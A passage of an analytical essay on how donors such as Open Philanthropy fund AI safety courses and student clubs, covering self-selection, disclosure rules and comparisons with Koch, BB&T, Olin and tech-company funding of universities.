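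Selection is even stronger at MATS, an AI safety research fellowship that had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers in 2026. People who compete for places on AI safety fellowships have usually decided that the subject matters before they arrive. Most of the 123 respondents to MATS's 2025 alumni survey worked at AI safety organisations, but according to the survey analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, and alumni's views of how the fellowship affected them are subjective.

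Funders have also asked people already in the field what led them there. In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom were involved or interested in longtermist work, and asked what had been important in their journey towards it. It wanted to use the answers to make better grants to support such people and "increase their number". It invited mostly people whom its staff or advisers knew.

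The survey is a sensible way to find out which programmes successful recruits remember, but it cannot show how often those programmes persuade anyone. A student who attended an EA club for a term, rejected its arguments and went into an unrelated career would not have received an invitation. If a club reached 1,000 students and two of them later took longtermist jobs, both might truthfully call the club important, but the survey would not include the other 998.

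The choice of respondents also affects which programmes are credited. When the career organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% named it as the EA resource that had most influenced their careers, and 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. A survey of people who had attended the Centre's conferences might well have reversed the order.

Surveys of the whole movement give some evidence that members change their minds after joining. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had switched their main cause since they became involved, and 54% of those (about 23% of all respondents) had moved towards reducing catastrophic and existential risk or improving the long-term future. In *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, highly engaged members wanted to give longtermist causes 38.9% of resources, compared with 29.7% for less engaged members.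 Involvement may have persuaded them, or people who already favoured longtermism may have found more reasons to stay involved.

### How a club can end in agreement without changing many minds

The beliefs of a club's remaining members are weak evidence that the club persuaded anyone. Suppose 200 students come to the first meeting, and 40 of them already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. By the end of the year, 35 students remain, and all of them believe it. The club may have persuaded some of them, or all 35 may have believed it from the start.

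| | Club A | Club B |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the first meeting | 200 | 200 |
| Already believed in the risk | 40 | 40 |
| Believers who stayed all year | 30 | 10 |
| Doubters who changed their minds and stayed | 5 | 25 |
| Doubters who left unconvinced | 155 | 135 |
| Members at the end of the year | 35 | 35 |
| Members at the end who believed in the risk | 35 | 35 |

In both clubs, belief in AI risk rises from 20% at the first meeting to 100% at the end of the year. But only five of Club A's 160 doubters (about 3%) changed their minds, compared with 25 (about 16%) in Club B. A critic who visited either club in May would find complete agreement and might suspect indoctrination. The former Columbia organiser's report that members converge on AI safety could describe either club.

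A survey at the first meeting would help. If the clubs matched each member's answers from the start and end of the year, they would find that five members changed their minds in Club A and 25 in Club B, but they still would not know how many would have done so without a club. If three of every 160 similar doubters who never attended came to believe in the risk that year because of the news, Club A would have persuaded only about two of the five.

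It is similarly hard to tell whether universities make students more left-wing. Graduates may differ politically from other people because of their teachers or university friends, or because they already differed at 18. Donor-funded economics courses for American judges were easier to study because researchers could compare a judge's rulings before and after the course.

### Career changes as a measure of success

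BlueDot Impact promised in its founding statement that participants would "engage deeply and critically" with the literature. It has more recently described its goal as not only to educate people but to get them "working on the most important problems". It advertises on its website that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. Coefficient Giving, which funds BlueDot, has a similar aim for its capacity-building grants.

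Critics take this as an admission that the teaching is a means of recruitment. Organisers who must report career changes have a reason to spend time on students who are nearly convinced and neglect those with the best objections.

Funders can answer that many professional programmes count graduates' careers as a measure of success. A medical school wants its graduates to practise medicine, and few people would call that indoctrination. Most of the people BlueDot helped enter the field had already told it they wanted to work there. This is a good defence of a training course for people who have already chosen AI safety. It works less well for a first-year seminar or a club's introductory evening, where many students have not yet decided whether the problem is real. Open Philanthropy did not ask for career outcomes in the published terms of its university course grants, so those grants were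 closer to ordinary teaching in this respect.

Self-selection weakens the charge of indoctrination, but it also means donors get less for their money. BlueDot's 2022 course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 new entrants, but about £7,500 for each of the 20 who had shown no earlier interest. To justify the expense, a funder has to argue that the course changed what people did, and a critic can use the same evidence to argue that it influenced them too much.

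### A study that could answer the question

A good study would use courses or club programmes that have more applicants than places. The organisers would admit students by lottery and promise the rest a place the following year. While they wait, the students not admitted could take a programme of the same length on another subject, such as pandemics. Because admission was random, the two groups should start with similar beliefs and ambitions.

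The researchers would survey everyone before the programme, at the end, and one and three years later. They would compare all the students who won a place, including those who dropped out, with all the students who did not win one. Leaving out the dropouts would repeat the mistake of counting only the 35 members left in May.

Students would estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI, rank that risk against other problems and write the best case against their own view. Graders would mark the essays without knowing which group each student was in. If a programme raised students' estimates but not the quality of their essays, it would have persuaded them without teaching them much. If the essays improved while some students' estimates rose and others' fell, it would be hard to argue that the programme was indoctrinating them.

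The researchers would need about 180 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in opinion as large as the one in the first Riverside study, 43% against 29%. Career effects are harder to detect, and the researchers would need about 430 in each group if the programme doubled the share of students who went into AI safety from 5% to 10%. Few campus clubs are that large, but a foundation that funds many of them could pool their applicants and pay independent researchers to run the lottery.

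The same study could test whether adding critics to the reading list changes what students conclude or only makes the syllabus look fairer. Half of the discussion groups, chosen at random, would read a leading sceptic each week alongside the usual authors, while the other half would read only the usual authors.

The lottery would also deal with the problem that made BlueDot's figures hard to interpret. A new AI model or a serious accident could easily change students' minds during the three years, but both groups would hear the same news.

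## Who discloses the funding, and to whom

Open Philanthropy's website lists how much the foundation paid for Daniel Brown's alignment course at Utah, but a student taking the course would have had no particular reason to look there. The public, the university, the instructor's colleagues and the students all have an interest in knowing who paid for a course, but they depend on different people to tell them. Students are in the weakest position because no general rule seems to require anyone to tell them.

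| Audience | Who tells them now | Under what rule |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Mostly the donor | Tax law covers foundations and charities; the rest is voluntary |
| The university | The donor or the instructor | The university's own rules on grants and outside income |
| Colleagues | The instructor, if anyone | No general rule for courses |
| Students | The instructor, if anyone | No general rule |

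### What donors publish

Coefficient Giving lists the vast majority of its grants in its databases, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. It makes exceptions when publicity could endanger grantees, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective. An older policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gives the example of grantees working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information to prepare a response.

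The foundation used to explain more. In 2016, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called sharing what it was learning a core value in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. Until mid-2025 it wrote a short public summary of most grants, and much of what outsiders know about the course grants comes from those summaries. When it changed its name later that year, it said its early level of transparency had become impractical as it grew.

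Grants to student organisers are especially hard to trace. Since 2023, Open Philanthropy has left recipients' names off most of its pages about grants to individuals, and it has removed some names from older pages. It also groups similar grants on a single page, as it did for its university organiser fellowship. To find out whether a club's president has a grant from the foundation, a student may have to ask the president.

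The course grants are better documented. Coefficient Giving still names all 17 grantees or teams and links to 12 of their syllabi, though the list omits the amounts.

### Gaps in the public record

In its November 2026 bulletin, Manifund identified three large Coefficient grants that were missing from the foundation's public database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, and the recent grants to Redwood Research and for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Together they total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that Coefficient's main AI fund had listed for 2026, so anyone who relied on the database alone would have badly underestimated the foundation's spending. The foundation had announced all three grants elsewhere. It usually takes a few months to update the database, which may explain the gap.

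Some other funders publish less. In June, the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising at least $130 million in AI grants, but by November it had not released a list of them. The Transformative AI Fund had published no grants nearly three months after its launch. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors but gives no totals on its website.

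Recipients sometimes ask for privacy. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the Long-Term Future Fund's grants over the previous 16 months. Of the fund's 327 grantees, 52, or about one in six, asked it not to report on them publicly. They received $1.41 million, about 12% of the money it paid out. Their grants averaged about $27,000, roughly the size of a course grant, but there is no evidence that any of them paid for teaching. The fund at least published the number and total value of these grants, so readers know how much is missing from the public record.

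Disclosure can also be incomplete when money passes through several organisations. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy, as the report discloses. A club that truthfully named the fund as its sponsor would have left out the fund's largest donor. The same can happen now with BlueDot Impact's small grants, since Coefficient supports BlueDot.

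Manifund built its Trace database partly to fill such gaps. *Announcing Trace* explains that Manifund's staff kept struggling to find out how much an organisation had raised and what a funder was paying for. Trace also draws on recipients' own disclosures, and anyone can suggest corrections. The staff label their estimates as such, and Manifund cites an essay called "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics" on Trace's information page.

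These estimates help to show the size of the field but give little information about who received the money. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, has given $47 million in total, but it can itemise only 9% of that. A dean probably couldn't tell from the estimate whether any of the other 91% went to someone in her department.

### What the law requires

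American private foundations must list their grants in an annual tax return, Form 990-PF, which is open to the public. Public charities file a different form that lists most U.S. recipients of more than $5,000. These returns can confirm that a university received money, but a description such as "general support" will not identify a course. A foundation that uses the calendar year can get an extension until November of the next year, so a grant from January 2025 might not appear for 22 months.

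Wealthy donors can also give through limited liability companies, which do not have to publish their grants, or through donor-advised funds. The organisation that runs a donor-advised fund reports its grants but does not have to name the donor who recommended them. Inside Philanthropy pointed out in 2024 that even billionaires with excellent public grant databases often give this way, so outsiders cannot know whether the databases are complete.

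British charities publish annual accounts but do not have to keep a public database of every grant, though some do so voluntarily. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation publishes all its grants and uses 360Giving, which helps grantmakers release their data openly, according to the foundation's *Transparency*. Freedom of information laws also cover British universities, so anyone can ask a university who funded a course, though it may withhold some personal or confidential details. American states have similar laws for public universities, so a student could try this route at Utah but not at Princeton, which is private.

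The best-known American rule about gifts to universities is Section 117 of the Higher Education Act. It requires a university to report any foreign source whose gifts and contracts total $250,000 or more in a calendar year, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2026).

The rule does not apply to Coefficient, which is American. It could apply to some newer donors, such as the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic or the Berlin foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund, to which the investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026. But none of the known course grants would have reached the threshold by itself, even from a foreign donor.

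A report under Section 117 might not name the donor, because the law requires only the donor's country when the source is not a government, according to *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities' Foreign Funders* (Quinn, 2026). About six years ago, the first Trump administration began demanding names and addresses as well. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, feared that donors could face religious or other persecution if their names became public. The Education Department replied that it would not publish the names.

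In the summer of 2026 the US Department of Education reversed its position and published the names of 92 foreign entities that appear on US government lists, linking them to gifts to particular universities. It also announced that it would release all the other names. After six delays, it was about to do so on 2 October when the Association of American Universities sued and won a temporary restraining order. In November Judge Tanya Chutkan issued a preliminary injunction, writing that there was "little to no coherence" in the decision to publish. The case continues.

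The DETERRENT Act, a bill before Congress, would lower the reporting threshold to $50,000, and to zero for countries and entities of concern, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee's *DETERRENT Act one pager* (2025). The House passed it by 241 votes to 169 in March 2025, according to AAMC's *House Passes Bill Impacting Financial Contributions*. The government was still urging Congress to pass it in November 2026, according to IANS's *US flags $900 million in university funding from 'countries of concern'* (2026). Even a zero threshold would require disclosure only to the government, and professors would not have to tell their classes.

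### What universities and colleagues learn

A university normally knows about a grant it receives, because someone has to accept and administer the money. Conflict-of-interest policies instead cover the outside income of individual staff. Many American policies follow a federal rule for health research, under which researchers report outside payments above $5,000 but not the salary their own university pays them. Instructors would probably not have to report summer salary that a foundation funds through the university. They might have to report a grant paid directly to them, but the federal rule applies only to people working on research that the US Public Health Service funds, so it doesn't cover most philosophers.

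The grants office may know about the money while the instructor's colleagues do not. This matters when a department decides which electives to offer. Colleagues who know that one proposal comes with $40,000 can ask whether they would want the course without the money, and whether the same donor already pays for others. Most journals require academics to name the funders of their papers, but course proposals have no equivalent convention.

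### What students learn

Open Philanthropy's published terms for course grants required instructors to report to the foundation but did not mention telling students who had paid. Instructors could still choose to tell them. When Adam Elga and Calvin Baker's Princeton seminar began in 2023, Baker posted the reading list on an effective altruism forum and thanked the foundation for its course development grant. The same acknowledgment in a syllabus would tell students the most important fact, which is who paid.

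Nobody seems to have counted how many of the other funded instructors told their classes about the funding. The foundation has copies of several syllabi, including Timmerman's, on its website, where readers can easily see the connection. Students who get a syllabus from their professor will see the connection only if the professor has mentioned it.

Open Philanthropy was more careful in its footnote about the courses it admired but had not funded. There it disclosed that it supported organisations led by some of the teachers. This is a good model, because a grant that sustains a teacher's institute may influence the teacher more than $30,000 for a course. But few students read the footnotes on a foundation's website.

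The usual argument for telling students who funds a course is that it helps them judge what they hear. The students who met Ajeya Cotra in Esvelt and Michael Specter's class at MIT may well have known that she worked for Open Philanthropy. If they also knew that the foundation had paid for the course, they could have asked why nobody on the other side of the argument had come.

Students also have a more direct interest in disclosure, because instructors had to send the foundation their students' course evaluations. Students probably assume that they are writing these for the teacher and the university, and they should know if a donor will read them too.

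### Objections to telling students

Stigma, however strong, is a poor reason to keep a donor's name from students, though some people worry that disclosure would lead students to dismiss a good course. Students who learn about the donor later may trust the teacher less than if they had known from the start. Withholding the name to avoid stigma also resembles the reasoning of the Stanford organisers who left effective altruism out of their club's invitation. The stigma is real, but its strength is uncertain. In notes on a grant for work on the regulation of prediction markets, Linchuan Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that effective altruism connections were probably a mild advantage in 2022 and a moderate liability in 2023. The grantee and his collaborator disagreed and thought the connection still helped.

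A second objection is that universities would be singling out one group of donors. Companies and wealthy alumni also pay for teaching, and professors rarely begin a course by listing all their past and present funders. Applying the same rule to all sponsors, including AI companies, would answer this objection. Universities could limit the rule to money for the course itself and to large, current grants that support the instructor's post or research, so professors would not have to mention a travel grant from ten years ago.

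The political attacks of 2026 are a more serious concern, because an instructor who named an effective altruist donor could become a target for officials or online critics. Promises of confidentiality may not reassure anyone, since in the Section 117 dispute the government tried to publish names it had said it would keep private. But Coefficient's website already names the instructors who received course grants, so they would face little further risk from telling a class of 30. If an instructor faces threats, the university could inform enrolled students without putting the statement online.

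### Whether disclosure helps people discount bias

Experiments on disclosure give mixed results. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars, with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, so their estimates were worse than without disclosure.

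A teacher with a course grant is in a different position, because the grant does not pay more for each student who agrees. But the experiment shows why we shouldn't assume that people can correct for a bias once they know about it. Students told that a foundation worries about AI still have to work out what is missing from the reading list, which is hard for newcomers to the subject.

Disclosure can also make people too suspicious. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial, and they discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. Students might likewise become suspicious of a funded course without getting better at telling whether it is fair.

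Disclosure can even pressure people to follow advice they distrust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people who heard about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A student whose professor will grade the final paper could easily feel similar pressure.

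None of these experiments involved a university course or a philanthropic donor, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that the university should issue the statement, that it should be specific, and that students should get something to check it against. For Maria, the hypothetical philosopher with a $44,000 course grant, it might read:

> Open Philanthropy gave the university $44,000 to develop this course, including $10,000 for the instructor's summer salary. The foundation wants more people to work on risks from advanced AI. It saw an outline and some possible readings before making the grant, but it has no control over the final readings or grades. After the course it will receive the syllabus, the final assignment, enrolment figures and your course evaluations. The instructor has no other funding from the foundation. The reading list marks authors who disagree with the foundation's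 views.

If the money came through a pooled fund, the statement should also name the fund's largest known donor. A club has no syllabus, but it could name its funders in the invitation to its first meeting.

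## How other donor-funded courses and centres compare

Many donors with strong opinions have paid for university teaching, and some got far more control than Open Philanthropy asked for in its course grants. The cases below differ in the donor's say over hiring and content, in secrecy and scale, and in what happened when the terms became known. The Charles Koch Foundation's agreements with two American universities are the usual benchmark because outsiders eventually read them.

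### The Charles Koch Foundation at Florida State

Charles Koch is a billionaire industrialist and libertarian whose foundation supports teaching and research on free markets. In 2007 its representatives approached Florida State University, which was short of money after state budget cuts. The foundation proposed to give the economics department nearly $6.6 million for five professors, other staff and new undergraduate programmes, according to *Fine Print, Restrictive Grants, and Academic Freedom*, an AAUP article by Kent Miller and Ray Bellamy. Both are critics of the deal and have long ties to the university.

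Under the 2008 agreement, the foundation chose an advisory board. The board decided which candidates qualified for the foundation's money and reviewed the professors' work to make sure it served the foundation's "objectives and purposes". The foundation could stop paying if it was dissatisfied. It also made funding conditional on the department chair getting a raise and staying in the job until the programme was running.

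The agreement attracted little attention until 2011, when Miller and Bellamy wrote about it in a local newspaper. The university's president then asked the faculty senate to investigate. Its committee found that the department had made its appointments properly, but that some clauses could have given outsiders undue influence over them. The president told WFSU (2011), a public broadcaster, that the Koch representative on the board had not listed either of the two professors who got the jobs.

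The committee also found problems with the teaching. It wanted the university to suspend approval of a new course called "Market Ethics" until the course's connection to the gift was clear. It also found that part of the department had taken over large introductory courses, which reached an estimated 7,000 students a year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's 17 course grantees would teach about 500 students in total if each course had 30, not counting the free online course on effective altruism.

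The university and the foundation revised their agreement in 2013. Academe Blog's *An MOU Relating to a Grant from the Koch Foundation* (2015) reproduces most of the text, which sets out a new way of filling the professorships:

1. The department nominates a candidate under its usual procedures.
2. The dean approves the choice, and the department makes an offer.
3. The university tells the foundation about the candidate and asks it to fund the post.
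4. The foundation can refuse, but the candidate still gets the job.

This order is a safeguard because the university has to be willing to pay for the professor itself. In a statement defending the new terms, Florida State University reported that the faculty senate's steering committee saw no restriction on academic freedom. The department's chair argued that it would violate his colleagues' academic freedom to stop them from applying to a foundation because other people disliked it. The same argument would apply to a philosopher who wants a grant from Coefficient Giving.

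The revised agreement still favoured people who shared the donor's outlook. The university promised to recruit professors who supported the agreement's objectives, which included advancing the "understanding and practice" of free, voluntary processes based on private property. An economist who wanted much heavier regulation might not have qualified. The agreement also provided for a teaching specialist, whose funding depended each year on a satisfactory evaluation from the department and a three-member advisory board. The board had to be unanimous, so the one member chosen by the foundation could have blocked funding for a teacher who did not advance the objectives. Open Philanthropy's published terms for course grants had no similar conditions.

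### George Mason University

Koch and his foundation gave much more to George Mason University in Virginia, an estimated $100 million between 2005 and 2015. That figure comes from AAUP's *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*, by Bethany Letiecq, a George Mason professor who campaigned for the university to publish its agreements with donors. Most of the money went to the economics department and to a law and economics centre that holds workshops for judges.

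In 2014 the university's president, Ángel Cabrera, insisted that donors had no power over hiring, writing, "Academic freedom is never for sale. Period." In April 2018, after students sued for access to the records, the university released ten agreements it had found in a file cabinet, covering professorships at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank on campus. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reports that a five-member committee chose each professor and that the donors could name two of its members. The foundation had similar rights over advisory boards that could recommend firing a professor whose performance fell short.

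Cabrera admitted that the agreements did not protect "academic independence" as well as he thought every gift should, but said they had not given donors control. He presumably meant that a donor's nominees held only two of the five seats. Two votes can still decide an appointment if the other three members split two to one, because the nominees can then give the job to the candidate whom most of the academics opposed.

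The Koch Foundation replied that the agreements were old and inactive and that its newer ones had no such clauses. Higher Ed Dive reported that the agreements on economics posts, signed between 2003 and 2011, had expired or been voided. An internal review of 314 agreements that paid for faculty posts found potential problems in 29, or about 9%.

A newer gift shows how a donor can influence a university's own spending. In 2016 the law school received $10 million from the Koch Foundation and $20 million from an anonymous donor, and took the name of the late Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. In return, the university agreed to fund 12 law posts for at least ten years and to notify the donor immediately if the school's dean changed. Letiecq points out that such funding commitments can leave less money for other departments. A course grant could have a similar but much smaller effect if a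 department kept the course going at its own expense.

George Mason tightened its rules in 2019 to require that any conditions on a gift be in writing and on the public record. But the students lost their lawsuit when the Virginia Supreme Court ruled that the private foundation that handles the university's gifts does not have to disclose its records, according to The Conversation's *Why some public universities get to keep their donors secret*.

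The Charles Koch Foundation also changed its practices. *From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence*, a study of 72 Koch agreements from 1990 to 2024, finds that most of those signed up to 2013 let donors sit on hiring committees. It argues that later agreements make donor influence harder to see, partly by using the language of academic freedom. The foundation says in an open letter that it dropped the hiring clauses because universities attracted good candidates without its help and because critics could use the clauses to misrepresent its intentions.

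The foundation now publishes its major multi-year agreements with universities. But the Center for Media and Democracy, an advocacy group critical of Koch, found that $182.7 million, or 45% of the foundation's university funding from 2018 to 2022, went to institutions with no published agreement. Some of those grants may have been too small or too short to qualify for publication. On these figures, the foundation gave universities about $406 million over the five years, nearly 500 times the likely cost of Open Philanthropy's course programme.

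### BB&T and Ayn Rand

The bank BB&T's charitable foundation went further than Koch in controlling what students read. In 2008 it gave Florida State $3 million to encourage discussion of the moral foundations of capitalism. When Miller and Bellamy asked for the agreement, they received a two-page document that referred to an attached letter. They had to ask again for the letter, which contained most of the conditions:

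- The economics department would create a course on morals and ethics in economic systems, with the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand as required reading.
- The finance department would add material on free markets, self-interest and individualism to courses it already required.
- Every undergraduate in the business college would receive a copy of Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.
- The university would consult the Ayn Rand Institute about whom to invite to a series of lectures.
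- The programme would support a student club called Students in Free Enterprise.

This is plainly content control. The economics chair said he would be happy to teach Rand, though he had apparently not considered it before the university received the money. Miller and Bellamy did not know how closely the university had followed the conditions, so the letter is better evidence of what BB&T wanted than of what students learned.

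The Florida State gift resembles effective altruist funding in some ways. Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for copies of a book it admired, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and it has funded student clubs. But the copies were for conference attendees, and nobody had to read the book to pass a course. Kevin Esvelt and Michael Specter's class on AI at MIT was lopsided, but as far as anyone knows, they chose to make it that way. A Florida State lecturer who replaced Rand with one of her critics would have broken the terms of the gift.

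### A course that changed how judges ruled

The most successful donor-backed teaching of this kind may have been a two-week law and economics course for American judges. Law and economics evaluates legal rules largely by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. It was a fringe interest in law schools until conservative and business donors began funding it. The most important donor was the John M. Olin Foundation, which spent tens of millions of dollars on law and economics programmes at leading law schools before it closed in 2005.

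Olin also supported the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, according to Tech Deeps' *Manne seminars* (2019). The legal scholar Henry Manne started the institute in 1976. He later recalled writing to 11 large companies, stressing what the course might mean for antitrust law, and getting $10,000 from each. The donors paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and their families could come too. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

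Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed judges' rulings. They studied only judges who attended at some point, because those who never attended had ruled differently from attendees even before the course. They compared the change in each judge's rulings after the course with the change over the same period among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

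The comparison works only if judges did not choose to attend just when their views were changing anyway. The institute admitted judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so some judges had to wait for a later session for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so it is unlikely that judges who had taken the course simply received different cases.

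The study drew on about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences. Ash and colleagues used software to measure how closely the wording of each written opinion resembled that of law and economics, and recorded how judges voted and whether they sent people to prison.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up about half a standard deviation among early attenders | The effect faded over time |
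| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been moving that way |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up about 30 points in the short run | The data cover only about 5% of cases |
| Prison sentences in criminal cases | Up about 6 points | The effect was clear for only about two years |

The course had no clear effect on conservative votes in cases unrelated to economics, which suggests the judges were applying what they had learned and had not simply become more conservative. Sentencing also fits this interpretation. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, liked to begin with the argument for legalising recreational drugs. After the course, prison sentences rose by 8 points for other crimes but by only 4 points for drug crimes, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

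Ash and colleagues also estimated the course's wider effect, using their lowest figure for the rise in conservative votes in economic cases, 5 percentage points. Before the course, 46% of the judges' votes in those cases were conservative, so this rise means that about 9% of the remaining 54% changed (0.05 ÷ 0.54). Since 40% of appeal judges attended, the rise across all of them would be about 2 points (0.05 × 0.4). Conservative voting rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for about a tenth of that increase.

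The evidence on judges is the strongest that donor-backed teaching can change conduct. The Riverside experiments on meat used real students, but no donor with a stake in the result had paid for the teaching, and the change was in what students ate for lunch. BlueDot Impact counted graduates who entered AI safety but had no comparison group. The judges were experienced professionals with life tenure, and their decisions affected workers, companies and defendants.

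The study still has a serious weakness, because in most versions of the analysis the judges' voting on agencies was already changing in the three years before they attended. The pattern disappears under other reasonable assumptions, but Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may have signed up because they were already becoming more conservative. Besides teaching, the institute sent judges further material and invited them to later events. Republican appointees who attended were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Those contacts may explain part of the effect.

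For critics of effective altruist funding, the most useful finding is that the course worked without crude bias. Its ideas all came from mainstream economics. The lecturers included the liberal economist Paul Samuelson, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later one of the Supreme Court's leading liberals, praised the course. But George Priest, who often taught there, recalled that Manne kept liberal economists to harmless topics, such as supply and demand. A list of readings or speakers can therefore look balanced when the teaching is not. Donors can also get much of what they want by choosing a subject whose standard methods tend to favour their side.

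Defenders can reply that the judges may have learned something true. A change in their conduct is evidence that the teaching worked, and showing that the change was bad takes a separate argument. Ash and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that judges with this kind of training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed, which suggests that the training improved their rulings.

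An AI safety course would probably have a weaker effect, both because changing careers is harder than changing a ruling and because AI safety has far fewer agreed methods than economics. Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges partly because it is a rigorous discipline with agreed methods.

### Donors on the left and a foreign government

Progressive donors also pay universities to change how people think about the economy. In 2022 the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Network announced more than $40 million for academic centres to develop alternatives to neoliberalism, the broadly free-market approach Koch favours. The money went to Harvard, Howard, Johns Hopkins, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Santa Fe Institute. The donors were as open about their aim as Koch was, and any objection to a foundation promoting longtermism applies here too. No clauses giving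 either donor a vote on hiring seem to have become public, though Koch's took years to do so.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking, which the investor George Soros helped to found, helped to pay for a more direct attempt to change teaching. In the CORE Econ project, economists wrote a free introductory textbook that gives more attention to inequality and the environment than older ones did. Universities in many countries have used it. A shared textbook can influence far more students than a seminar, but anyone can read it online, so critics can check whether it is fair without seeing a contract.

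China's Confucius Institutes gave their funder much more control. These centres taught Chinese language and culture inside foreign universities, usually with teachers and materials from China. Most of the agreements behind them had confidentiality clauses. In 2014 the AAUP urged American universities to close the institutes unless the universities could control all academic matters and let everyone on campus read the agreements. The United States had about 100 institutes at their peak, and nearly all have since closed.

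Many Confucius Institutes closed after Congress restricted Pentagon funding for universities that hosted them, so concerns about national security probably mattered more than concerns about academic freedom. If the political attacks on effective altruism reached universities, a department might have to give up a grant even if its terms were fair.

### Technology companies

Companies that develop AI also fund the people who study its ethics. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to start an institute for ethics in AI. Facebook and the university both described the institute as independent. But an institute that may need another grant after five years has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

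In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the published CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Among the 33 academics who had written about AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the total rose to 32.

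The second figure includes very weak ties, such as an internship many years earlier. Abdalla and Abdalla could not find out who funded about a third of the ethics researchers. If none of those researchers had any tie to the companies, the share with some tie would fall from 97% to 65%.

Their figures also weaken the charge that companies were targeting critics. Of the AI researchers whose funding they could establish, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received money directly from companies, compared with 29 of 66 (44%) of the other computer scientists. The companies seem to have funded AI in general, and people who wrote about its ethics were no more likely to receive money than their colleagues.

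Abdalla and Abdalla argue that companies' funding can influence academics without any plan to manipulate research, and they do not accuse the companies of having one. They compare this funding with the tobacco industry's. From 1954, American cigarette companies paid for research through a council that claimed to study the effects of smoking on health. The council spent most of its money on other subjects, and its staff rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous. Many of the studies it funded were good science. It could distort the field just by choosing topics carefully, and Open Philanthropy also had the power to choose topics.

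The comparison with tobacco is limited because the cigarette companies privately knew their product killed people and wanted to hide it, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted to publicize a danger it considered real. Its staff also had no product to protect, though some had close ties to AI companies.

The count ended in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But it shows that an AI ethics department is not automatically more independent than an AI safety course, because much of the outside money in both fields comes from people with a stake in the conclusions.

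### Measuring influence from what centres publish

Contracts show what a donor may do, but not whether the money affected anyone's work. Almond, Du and Papp looked for such an effect in reports from 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. For *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022), they used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences that mentioned particular energy sources.

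Centres heavily funded by fossil fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy. They were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, which exists to promote it. Centres that relied less on such funding were more positive about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. The centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford named the funders of only 23% of their reports.

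Bordoff and Heal (2025) raise serious objections in *Comments on Almond et al*. Bordoff works at the Columbia centre, which the study describes as fossil-funded, but anyone can check the arguments. The study's software rates the mood of a whole sentence and does not measure the writer's view of gas, so it gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas".

When Bordoff and Heal had ChatGPT assess the 1,556 sentences about gas from Columbia's reports, it rated 24% as positive, compared with 68% for the original software. About a third of the "sentences" were fragments of tables, references or page headings, and the original software had rated almost 80% of those as positive.

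Errors like these would matter less in a comparison between centres if they affected every centre equally, but the centres study different subjects. Columbia's centre writes about gas pipelines and Russia's war in Ukraine, while several of the others concentrate on climate change, so the centres would discuss gas differently whoever funded them. Bordoff and Heal also point out that the centres with less fossil fuel money were more positive about oil, which is hard to explain if funding drives the results. The study is therefore weak evidence that donors changed what the centres wrote.

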